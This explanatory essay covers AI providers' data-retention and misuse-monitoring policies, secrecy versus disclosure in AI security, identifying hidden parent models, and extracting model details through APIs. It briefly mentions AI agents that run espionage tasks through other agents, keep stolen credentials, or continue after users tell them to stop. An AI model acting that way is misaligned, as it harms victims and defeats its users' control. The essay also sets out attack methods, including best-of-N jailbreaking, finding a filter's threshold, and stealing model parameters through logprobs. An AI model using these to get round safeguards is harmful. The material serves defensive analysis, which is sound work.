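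On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, with extra safeguards on Fable. It began keeping all prompts and outputs of these "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, including those from customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated, and there was no opt-out. Customers who refused had to stay with older models.

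Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that a safety filter cannot detect a pattern across requests if it checks each one separately and keeps no record. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that kept no record would treat them as 300 unconnected requests and block most of them. Someone looking at the whole series would spot the attack long before the end.

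Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to recognise, because the individual steps may look like ordinary programming. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also wanted to detect criminals using a customer's stolen login, which requires knowing what that customer's traffic normally looks like.

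By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something, one of a small set of approved reviewers may look at it, and Anthropic records the access in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. The company deletes the conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from early September, reports that flagged content can be kept for up to two years.

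If Anthropic flagged 1 per cent of the 10,000 daily prompts in the earlier example and kept them for two years under that exception, the number of prompts exposed in a 60-day intrusion would rise only from 900,000 to 970,000. But the extra prompts would include a large share of the ones that looked alarming, such as a doctor's questions about poisons or a security team's notes on its own weaknesses.

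Customers objected mostly to who may hold and read their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many found the models difficult to use when their data was retained, especially in regulated industries. A company that lets another supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Strict rules limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, and would exclude an Anthropic reviewer. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined because it did not want to expose the secret questions it uses to test models.

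Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business if competitors did not adopt it. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system to detect misuse across requests. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the stored conversations to the customer's side.

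CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls this a reversal after pressure from businesses. Competition very likely affected the timing but is less likely to explain the design, since Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, and Bloomberg reported the story only a day after OpenAI's post.

The headline also overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum retention period for every Mythos-class model, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can have zero data retention with the Fable models while they wait for the new system, but only for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement. The hospital should get written confirmation that it is eligible before it sends any letters.

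### Detecting misuse without holding the conversations

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for stolen logins and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They also check for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into a database. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team must look up the conversations in the customer's own storage.

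The public beta began in November 2026. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, that cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data stay inside its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but customers pay to store, read and move the data.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which Convective says began rolling out on 22 September, is similar. Under zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In another version, it stays on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, such as repeated probing of the safeguards or an agent that carries on after its user told it to stop. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to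 act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

Zero data retention in this sense means that the provider stores none of the text. The text is still stored somewhere so that the monitoring can read it, and under Anthropic's design it is kept for the same 30 days, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. An intruder in a hospital's cloud account could therefore read as many of that hospital's prompts as an intruder at the provider could have read before. A single break-in at the provider would no longer expose the stored conversations of every hospital and bank, but a small clinic may guard its storage much less well than a large AI company would.

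In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said of OpenAI's system that detecting behaviour over time requires retaining some information, and that zero data retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer instead of removing it. A hospital that signs up therefore needs someone to read the alerts.

OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. After written notice, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers. It can then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that people do not review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than they looked in the summer. Both want to see patterns across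 requests and offer to leave the text with the customer, but can withdraw that offer.

### What the companies have not explained

Software that searches conversations for suspicious patterns must have access to the unencrypted text at some point, whoever holds the encryption keys. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our staff cannot see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems cannot see it". An intruder who took over the monitoring software might be able to read any text the software can access.

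*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes making this safer with confidential computing and remote attestation, among other techniques. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. With remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the program running there, and the customer's system releases the key only if that program is approved. The talk lists software updates among the remaining difficulties. Every update changes the program, so somebody has to check the new version before trusting it with the key, and few hospitals could do that themselves.

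OpenAI has since published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. Anthropic published one in June about its original 30-day rule, but its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does not explain where its software decrypts the text or what it stores afterward. As of early September, neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for flagging a conversation or published an independent audit of its design.

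It is also unclear how well the new systems catch the attacks that motivated them. A provider that holds everyone's logs can notice one criminal using accounts at five companies. If the logs sit in five separate cloud accounts, noticing this requires sharing information between them, and Anthropic does not say how that would happen. Alerting the customer works well if a thief has stolen the customer's login, but badly if the customer is the attacker. The filters on individual requests still apply to everyone, and the companies can choose which customers are eligible, which should reduce that danger. Neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks a 30-day window catches that single-request filters miss. Without them, an outsider can accept the argument for keeping data for some time but cannot tell whether 30 days is the right length.

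### Orders, logging duties and sales

Whoever holds the data sets the retention limit, but others can overrule it. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Until then, users could not rely on deleted chats disappearing within 30 days.

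The publishers then sought access to some of the chats OpenAI held. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million and produce only the relevant conversations, but in November 2025 the court ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. A senior judge upheld the order in January 2026, and a later order covered 88 million logs. Probably few of the people who wrote those chats expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive them, and removing names may not make the text anonymous.

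The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their data. This is the strongest practical argument for not keeping text at all, since a court cannot order a company to preserve text it does not have. The new monitoring systems weaken this argument a little because, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes, neither company has said whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers.

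Some laws set a minimum retention period instead of a maximum. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

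The hospital's disease predictor would probably have until August 2028 to comply. Six months is far longer than the 30 days in the earlier example, but the Act requires only records of events that help people trace risks and monitor the system, not copies of every letter. The hospital could log the time, the model version, a code for the request and any error, and still delete the text after 30 days. If it logs whole prompts because that is easier to program, it will have to keep far more sensitive material for six months than the Act requires.

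A failing company can also sell its stored conversations. Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats. In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than 32 million dollars, but the court still has to approve it. Character.AI says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who confided in a companion two years ago may soon have their chats held by a company they did not choose. If Character.AI had deleted chats after 30 days, the buyer would receive only the most recent month of them.

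## Whether withholding technical detail improves security

Deleting old prompts only limits what an attacker can steal from the hospital, while withholding details of how its system works might make breaking in harder. Security specialists have argued about this kind of secrecy since the nineteenth century, and most distrust it.

### Designing for an enemy who knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a good military cipher system should not need to be secret, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the same idea more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

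Neither of them meant that engineers should keep no secrets, because a cipher still needs a secret key. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. People can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from losing one, but a design is hard to vary. Engineers can also calculate how long it would take to guess a random key, since a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. Nobody can calculate how long an attacker will need to guess how a filter works.

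The name of a parent model is a poor secret by this standard. If an attacker knows that the hospital started from one of 400 published models, the name contains less than nine bits of information (2⁹ = 512). The hospital also can't change the secret without fine-tuning a different model.

Security by obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design to keep it safe. Hall and colleagues distinguish this from keeping some details secret on top of good defences, which they accept can work because attackers have to figure out how a system operates before looking for its flaws. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and tends to produce weaker designs over time.

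The hospital can tell which of these it is doing by imagining that the secret gets out. Suppose Nadia's assistant can read her whole mailbox and write to anyone, and the hospital is counting on nobody discovering a phrase that gets past its filter. Once someone does, every letter in the mailbox is at risk. If the assistant had only the narrower access from the meeting example, an attacker who discovered the phrase would learn little more than when she is free.

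AI models fit Kerckhoffs's rule less well than ciphers do. A cipher's design is separate from the private data, but Hall and colleagues point out that training makes this separation less clear, because a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. If the hospital's model has memorised patients' letters, an attacker who steals the parameters also gets some of the letters. The hospital can follow Kerckhoffs's rule only if it keeps such letters out of training or limits what the model learns from each one.

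### The case for openness

Withholding the details of a flaw does not remove it. An attacker may still find it independently, and if the operator has kept outsiders away, fewer people can find it before the attacker does.

Open source programmers have a saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Cryptographers act on this idea by inviting attacks. In 1991 the security company RSA offered prizes for solving the mathematical problem its cipher depends on. When NIST chooses a cryptographic standard, it runs a competition over several rounds, and entrants must publish a full description of their algorithm so that others can try to break it.

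Openness also helps people learn from one another's failures. Hall and colleagues give the example of SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The researchers who broke it could say at once that their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that resists quantum computers. If SIKE's designers had kept its design secret, users might have gone on trusting it.

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Thousands of specialists will examine a new encryption standard, but perhaps nobody will examine a disease predictor used by one hospital. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools also prohibit or deter volunteers from doing the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to redact their findings.

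The argument from public trust is that someone independent must see how a disease predictor works, because patients cannot judge it for themselves and may have no way to avoid it. Patients rely on certification and testing for bridges and medicines for the same reason. This argument supports showing the details to a competent inspector, but it does not depend on publishing them online or having many volunteers check them. Hall and colleagues say that their principles do not require disclosing every detail.

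There is also reason to be suspicious of organisations that cite security to justify secrecy. Swire (2001) argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that companies with monopoly power and government agencies both tend to hide more than is good for society. A later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competitive advantage as separate motives for secrecy. It is hard for outsiders to tell which motive an organisation is acting on.

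### The case for restraint

Kerckhoffs's advice works best for engineers who can build a system that stays secure even after an enemy inspects it. Cryptographers often can, but AI developers usually can't because, according to the NCSC, existing defences have significant limitations. When nobody knows how to fix a system's weaknesses, there is some value in withholding details of them from attackers.

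The NCSC's argument about reconnaissance is strongest when secrecy forces attackers to work where defenders can observe them. An attacker who can't practise privately on the parent model has to experiment on the live service, where the hospital can log the attempts and close the account. The attacker may still discover the withheld information, but has to risk detection to do so.

Published details also remain available after a system's use changes. The NCSC advises organisations to consider where they might use a model in future as well as where they use it now. A detailed paper about a research prototype may be harmless this year but help attackers target a medical product built from it two years later.

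The case for withholding technical details depends on outsiders having little useful advice to give the hospital in return for them. This is plausible for the settings of one hospital's filter, but much less so for software that thousands of hospitals run.

### Why soldiers and programmers disagree

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain how both could be right. In his model, whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

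| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: secrecy makes little difference | Military: keep it secret |

Swire's 2001 draft uses the example of a pit covered in leaves to explain why soldiers and programmers view secrecy differently. The pit works well against the first trespasser. If the trespasser survives, or a friend sees the fall, they will walk around it next time and can warn others. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned.

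Hackers can attack the same system every few minutes, which an army can't do to a fort. The US military was already reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers in 2001. Swire also imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. That would deter someone who has one copy and needs it to keep working, but a hacker with plenty of copies can try each way in until one works and then publicize it.

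A public chatbot is much more like the program than the fort, because people can query it repeatedly with little effort and share the queries that work. But its operator can make each attack more like a first attempt. For example, it can close accounts that show suspicious activity, so that attackers lose accounts as they learn. It can also keep changing the defences, which Swire compares to filling in old pits and digging new ones.

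Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it is there, whereas falling into a pit reveals the pit. A system that quietly records suspicious requests instead of refusing them immediately can likewise stay secret through many attacks, but it lets those requests through in the meantime.

Swire's later paper adds that secrecy suits organisations that know who their defenders are and can order them to act. A company that runs a model on its own servers is in roughly this position, because it can repair the model without telling anyone. But if thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, its developer can't warn them all without warning attackers too.

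### Five questions to ask about a disclosure

AI researchers took much of their thinking about secrecy from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the field had relied on it too heavily. Their paper is about research that people could misuse, such as a method for generating fake news, but its questions also apply to facts about a particular system.

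Withholding technical detail achieves little if attackers can discover it themselves or get it from other attackers. Researchers often add that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it at once. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Attackers can use published information only if they come across it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Running a working attack program takes very little skill, while applying a theoretical paper may take years of training. Information meant for defenders can also help attackers. For instance, the design of a burglar alarm is useful to burglars.

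Together, these two questions identify the attackers who gain most from a publication as those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Beginners fall outside it because they can't apply the knowledge, and the best experts because they could have worked it out without help. The size of the zone depends on what is published. A brilliant insight helps even very capable attackers, ready-made code helps less skilled ones, and trained parameters help those who can't afford to train a model. AI tools can probably bring more people into the zone. For example, the agents that identified forum users for a few dollars gave ordinary people something close to an investigator's skills.

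How much published technical detail helps defenders depends on whether they already know it and whether they have enough people to work on the problem. Large technology companies with their own researchers are more likely to know it already. A warning is most useful when a system could have many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one disclosed, and it adds little when there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology.

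Whether withholding technical detail improves security depends partly on whether a fix exists. Programmers can often repair a software flaw completely within weeks, but learning how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help a government build a better bomb shelter.

Some fixes are easier to spread than others. The owner of a website can change its code once for everybody. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

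Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the website. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

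This conclusion rests on examples rather than measurements, and it leaves out the other benefits of publishing science. It is also less convincing for attacks on AI systems than for attacks that use AI. For example, a hospital needs only an afternoon to change what its assistant is allowed to read, but it can't change how people recognise voices.

### GPT-2

The best-known test of withholding an AI model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text, but held back the trained parameters of its larger versions. The company worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It then released the model in stages and described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

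Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built and published their own version of OpenAI's model. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same and that withholding part of the work was therefore futile. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness.

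The students did show that people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had published. But they worked from OpenAI's description of the method, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that far more people can reproduce a result than could have thought of it. The replication is therefore good evidence that developers can't count on parameters staying scarce once the method is published, but much weaker evidence against keeping the method secret too. Not every propagandist could have trained a copy, but once the students published theirs, propagandists could use it instead of training their own.

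Gokaslan also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, since people who report software flaws often wait only about a month to disclose them. The comparison is not very helpful, because a month is often long enough to write a patch, while no similar fix exists for readers' willingness to believe a plausible article.

### A bug, a name and a threshold

The hospital might have to decide whether to disclose a bug in the software that searches its documents, the name of its assistant's parent model, or the threshold of its misuse filter. The answers to the five questions differ for each one.

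| | Software bug | Parent model's name | Filter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Quite likely, since others can find it | Often, if they can query the model | Yes, if the filter visibly blocks them |
| Can they use it? | Yes, especially with attack code | Yes, if they can download the parent | Yes, by staying just below it |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, everyone who runs the software | Yes, customers checking for known flaws | Barely, apart from auditors |
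| Does a fix exist? | Usually a complete one | Only partial ones, short of changing the parent | Lowering it, which blocks more honest users |
| Can the fix spread? | Yes, through an update | Slowly, one service at a time | At once, on the hospital's own servers |

The bug is the easiest of the three. Other hospitals run the same software, and they can't install a patch they haven't heard about. The supplier should publish the bug, normally after a delay to prepare the patch.

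The parent model's name belongs in Swire's information-sharing case, because disclosing it helps both attackers and defenders. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a published model, everyone who depends on a service built from it needs to know. The NCSC warns against revealing the name to adversaries, but it also tells organisations to understand their suppliers and suggests a "Machine Learning Bill of Materials" listing a system's components. A supplier can follow both pieces of advice by naming the parent model in its contract with the hospital but not in its advertising, although the name is more likely to leak as the supplier tells more customers.

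The strongest case for secrecy is for the threshold. Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score from 1 to 100 and blocks those that score 70 or more. An attacker who knows the threshold and has a copy of the scoring model can reword a request offline until it scores 69, then send it once. Without the threshold, the attacker has to test the live system. If the filter announces each refusal, the attacker can find the threshold in at most seven requests by repeatedly halving the range, because 2⁷ is more than 100. Secrecy therefore adds about seven requests to the attack, unless the hospital notices a user who keeps sending borderline questions. It helps more if the filter alerts a reviewer without telling the user, as Swire's hidden camera would.

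Hall and colleagues generally favour openness, but they recognise that publishing a measure can make a system worse at its job, because people tend to game a measure once they know that decisions depend on it. They know of no good parallel to this problem in computer security.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping detectors private. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector for it. When the team used the detector to discard the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The team could restore the detector's accuracy only by training it on many of these articles. An attacker with a copy of the hospital's filter could likewise use it to discard the requests it would catch.

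But a secret threshold can hide mistakes. If the filter blocks doctors who ask about overdoses, they can't tell whether the hospital chose the threshold sensibly. An auditor who can see the threshold and a sample of blocked requests could find out without helping attackers much.

### Whether a parent model's name stays secret

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that attacks prepared on a published parent model transfer best to the models derived from it. The name of a model's parent is therefore useful to an attacker, but withholding it helps only if attackers can't find it out another way.

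In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The parent model's name was public within two days. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer identified it within hours, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits employees of Kimi. A co-founder of Cursor called the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other tests.

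According to The Decoder, Cursor most likely kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build a leading model from scratch. If so, Cursor was secretive for commercial reasons, and any benefit to security was accidental.

A second investigation was more systematic. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. Users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its identity and got no credible answer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, ignored what the model said about itself and first compared its advertised limits on input and output length with those of the rest of the catalogue, which reduced 422 entries to six.

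Xi then sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and to other models and compared their token counts. If two models divide text into tokens in the same way, their counts should differ by a constant number, because any hidden instructions add the same amount every time. For the GLM family, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, the difference was exactly 75 tokens on both short and long texts. Three unrelated models appeared to match on short texts but not on longer ones. Xi's records from 23 August pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and three days later Z.ai revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

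The dates come from Xi's own logs, which Xi admits are weaker evidence than a prediction published in advance. In some other cases, including one model that had been anonymous for more than eight months, Xi could offer only tentative guesses or no verdict. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) cautions against treating matching token counts as proof of ancestry. A shared way of dividing text is better evidence that a model belongs to a family than that it came from a particular parent.

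Ox Alpha was also a developer's own model under a false name, whereas the hospital's assistant would be a fine-tuned version of somebody else's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested that situation directly. They sent the same random prompts to a model and its suspected parent and compared only the first token of each answer. For T prompts, the similarity of models f and g is

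μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same first token) ÷ T

A high μ does not prove that one model comes from another, because unrelated models often agree too. The researchers therefore also compared the model being tested with a set of unrelated models. If the hospital's assistant agrees with a suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with no unrelated model on more than 310, the gap is far too large to be chance, so the assistant probably comes from that parent. If it agreed with the suspected parent on only 315, the test would be inconclusive.

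Across more than 600 published models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real parent-and-child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it reported were real. However, the largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy retraining can erase the resemblance and that their test assumes nobody is trying to disguise the model.

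Researchers disagree about how reliable such methods are. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says that inferring a model's ancestry from its outputs alone "remains challenging" because the outputs vary so much. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* cites a study that found important limits in identification methods across 30 models and real services. But *Stemma* (2026) reports telling derived models from unrelated ones more consistently than earlier techniques across many kinds of adaptation. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current APIs also reveal enough for attackers to estimate a model's size and depth.

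Both Composer 2 and Ox Alpha were prominent products that experts could query as much as they liked. The parent model of an assistant that only the hospital's staff can use is much harder to identify, because outsiders can't query it. A parent model is therefore likely to stay secret longest in closed systems, which are already harder to attack, and to be identified soonest in the public services that most need protection.

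An attacker may not need to identify the parent model. Someone who has narrowed the candidates to six, as Xi did, can prepare attacks on all six and try each on the service. This takes six times as much preparation, nearly all of it on the attacker's own computers. The hospital loses little by leaving the model's name off its website, but it should decide what the assistant may read as if attackers knew the name.

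## Limiting what a model's answers reveal about the model

Leaving a model's details out of documents achieves little if its answers reveal them. Answers can reveal the name of the parent model, for example, so the hospital has to decide how much each answer should contain.

### From a bare answer to every probability

A language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities before choosing the next token. An API can return only the chosen text, or it can also include some of the scores or probabilities. The table lists four kinds of output, from least to most revealing, with invented examples.

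| Output | Example | Use to honest users | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Scan" | Deciding what to do | Shows only which inputs change the answer |
| Confidence score | "Scan", 83.12% | Seeing urgent patients first | Shows whether a small change to an input helped |
| Probabilities for the top few words | "scan" 62%, "refer" 21%, "wait" 9% | Spotting answers the model nearly didn't give | Gives clues to hidden prompts and how the model runs |
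| Probabilities for every word | About 100,000 numbers | Detailed research | Can reveal part of the model's design |

Suppose a fraudster wants the hospital's disease predictor to recommend scans that patients don't need. The fraudster raises one blood measurement slightly, and the score moves from 41.20 to 41.35 per cent. The fraudster now knows that the change helped and can keep raising the measurement. If the hospital returned only "no scan", the fraudster would learn nothing until a change was large enough to flip the answer. Exact scores also make membership inference easier.

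Rounding scores to the nearest 10 per cent would hide most small changes while still letting doctors rank patients roughly by urgency.

### How researchers measured OpenAI's models

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that OpenAI's and Google's APIs revealed one detail of this kind.

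Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The final layer multiplies the list by a fixed grid of parameters to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so only a small fraction of the scores can vary independently.

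Imagine a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words. It represents each prompt as two numbers, a and b. Its final layer scores "yes" as a, "no" as b, "maybe" as a + b, and "later" as a − b.

| Prompt | Internal numbers (hidden) | yes | no | maybe | later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 2, −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

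An attacker sees only the four scores for each prompt, but can notice that the third row equals the first minus the second. Every new row will be a multiple of the first row plus a multiple of the second, because only two numbers vary. The number of rows needed to build all the others, called the rank, is two here, the same as the width.

If Q is the table of scores, W the final layer and H the table of internal numbers, then Q = W × H, so the rank of Q cannot exceed the model's width. With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals the width.

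Computers round numbers, so rows from a real model never match exactly. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how much each additional independent direction contributed to the scores and looked for a sudden drop. For an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. For GPT-2 Small, which has an official width of 768, they found 757 directions, and further tests showed that the model effectively used only that many.

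Commercial APIs did not return every score, but they offered options that let the researchers work out the rest. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models. For under $20, they recovered the entire final layers of two older models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048). They reported finding gpt-3.5-turbo's width for under $200, although their detailed results list $800 for one version. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

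The team recovered only one layer of the model, and only up to an unknown mathematical transformation. They saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, which involve more than simple multiplication. But the interface OpenAI sold access to did reveal these widths, which the company had kept secret.

### What the defences cost

The attack relied on logit bias, an option that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. A hospital might use it to make a model answer only with codes from an approved list. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Anthropic had never offered this option, so its API was not vulnerable. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack on the other APIs but taken a useful tool from honest customers. Limiting the option to banning chosen tokens would have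 kept some of its uses.

Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google in December 2023, and by early March 2024 both companies had restricted requests that combined logit bias with log probabilities (the form in which APIs usually return token probabilities). Customers could still use either option alone. The attack remained possible, but the team had found that it cost about a tenth as much with both options together.

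A provider can also limit how many of these requests each customer makes. An attacker can get around this by opening several accounts, and comparing queries across accounts to detect this creates a privacy problem. Limits can be very restrictive. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a user reports reaching the daily maximum for log probabilities after three calls.

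Adding random noise to the scores gives limited protection, because an attacker can send the same prompt many times and average the results. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 40 repeats leaves only about a sixth of it (1/√40 ≈ 0.16). *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which this kind of noise started to fail at around 40 repeats. The paper proposes calculating the noise from a secret key and the model's internal numbers, so that identical prompts always get identical noise and averaging removes none of it. The best version resisted every attack tested and kept output quality high, but someone may still devise a better attack.

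The last option is to change the model itself. Carlini and colleagues added fake dimensions to GPT-2 Small, which made it look 1,024 dimensions wide. This has little effect on the model's answers, but it hides only the width, so a provider would need other defences for everything else the scores reveal.

### What outsiders can still work out

Researchers have since extracted more information from log probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model used for its scores, using only 20 log probabilities from one request. The format is a minor secret, but knowing it could reveal that a provider had quietly switched to a cheaper way of running the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how to reconstruct hidden prompts from log probabilities.

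Providers now offer log probabilities much less often. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, by a Google engineer (Dong, 2025), still promoted them to developers as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Gemini's 3.X models no longer return them, according to a reply to J_Kvt, who had asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them whenever reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither page gives security as the reason.

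Honest users also lose useful information when a provider withholds log probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asks for another way to score a model's confidence. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes using log probabilities to detect, at very little cost, when a provider has changed a model. A hospital that has tested a model, for example, would want to know if its supplier later changed it.

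Removing most of the numbers has made attacks much more expensive without stopping them. Ellis and colleagues estimated the width and total size of models using only the log probability of each chosen token and the model's response time. Across 32 open-weight models, their width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average, and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of total size were off by roughly half. The method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically about 400 billion per model, which would cost 400,000 dollars at one dollar per million tokens. Few attackers would pay this for a rough estimate, and the researchers did not test the method on a commercial model.

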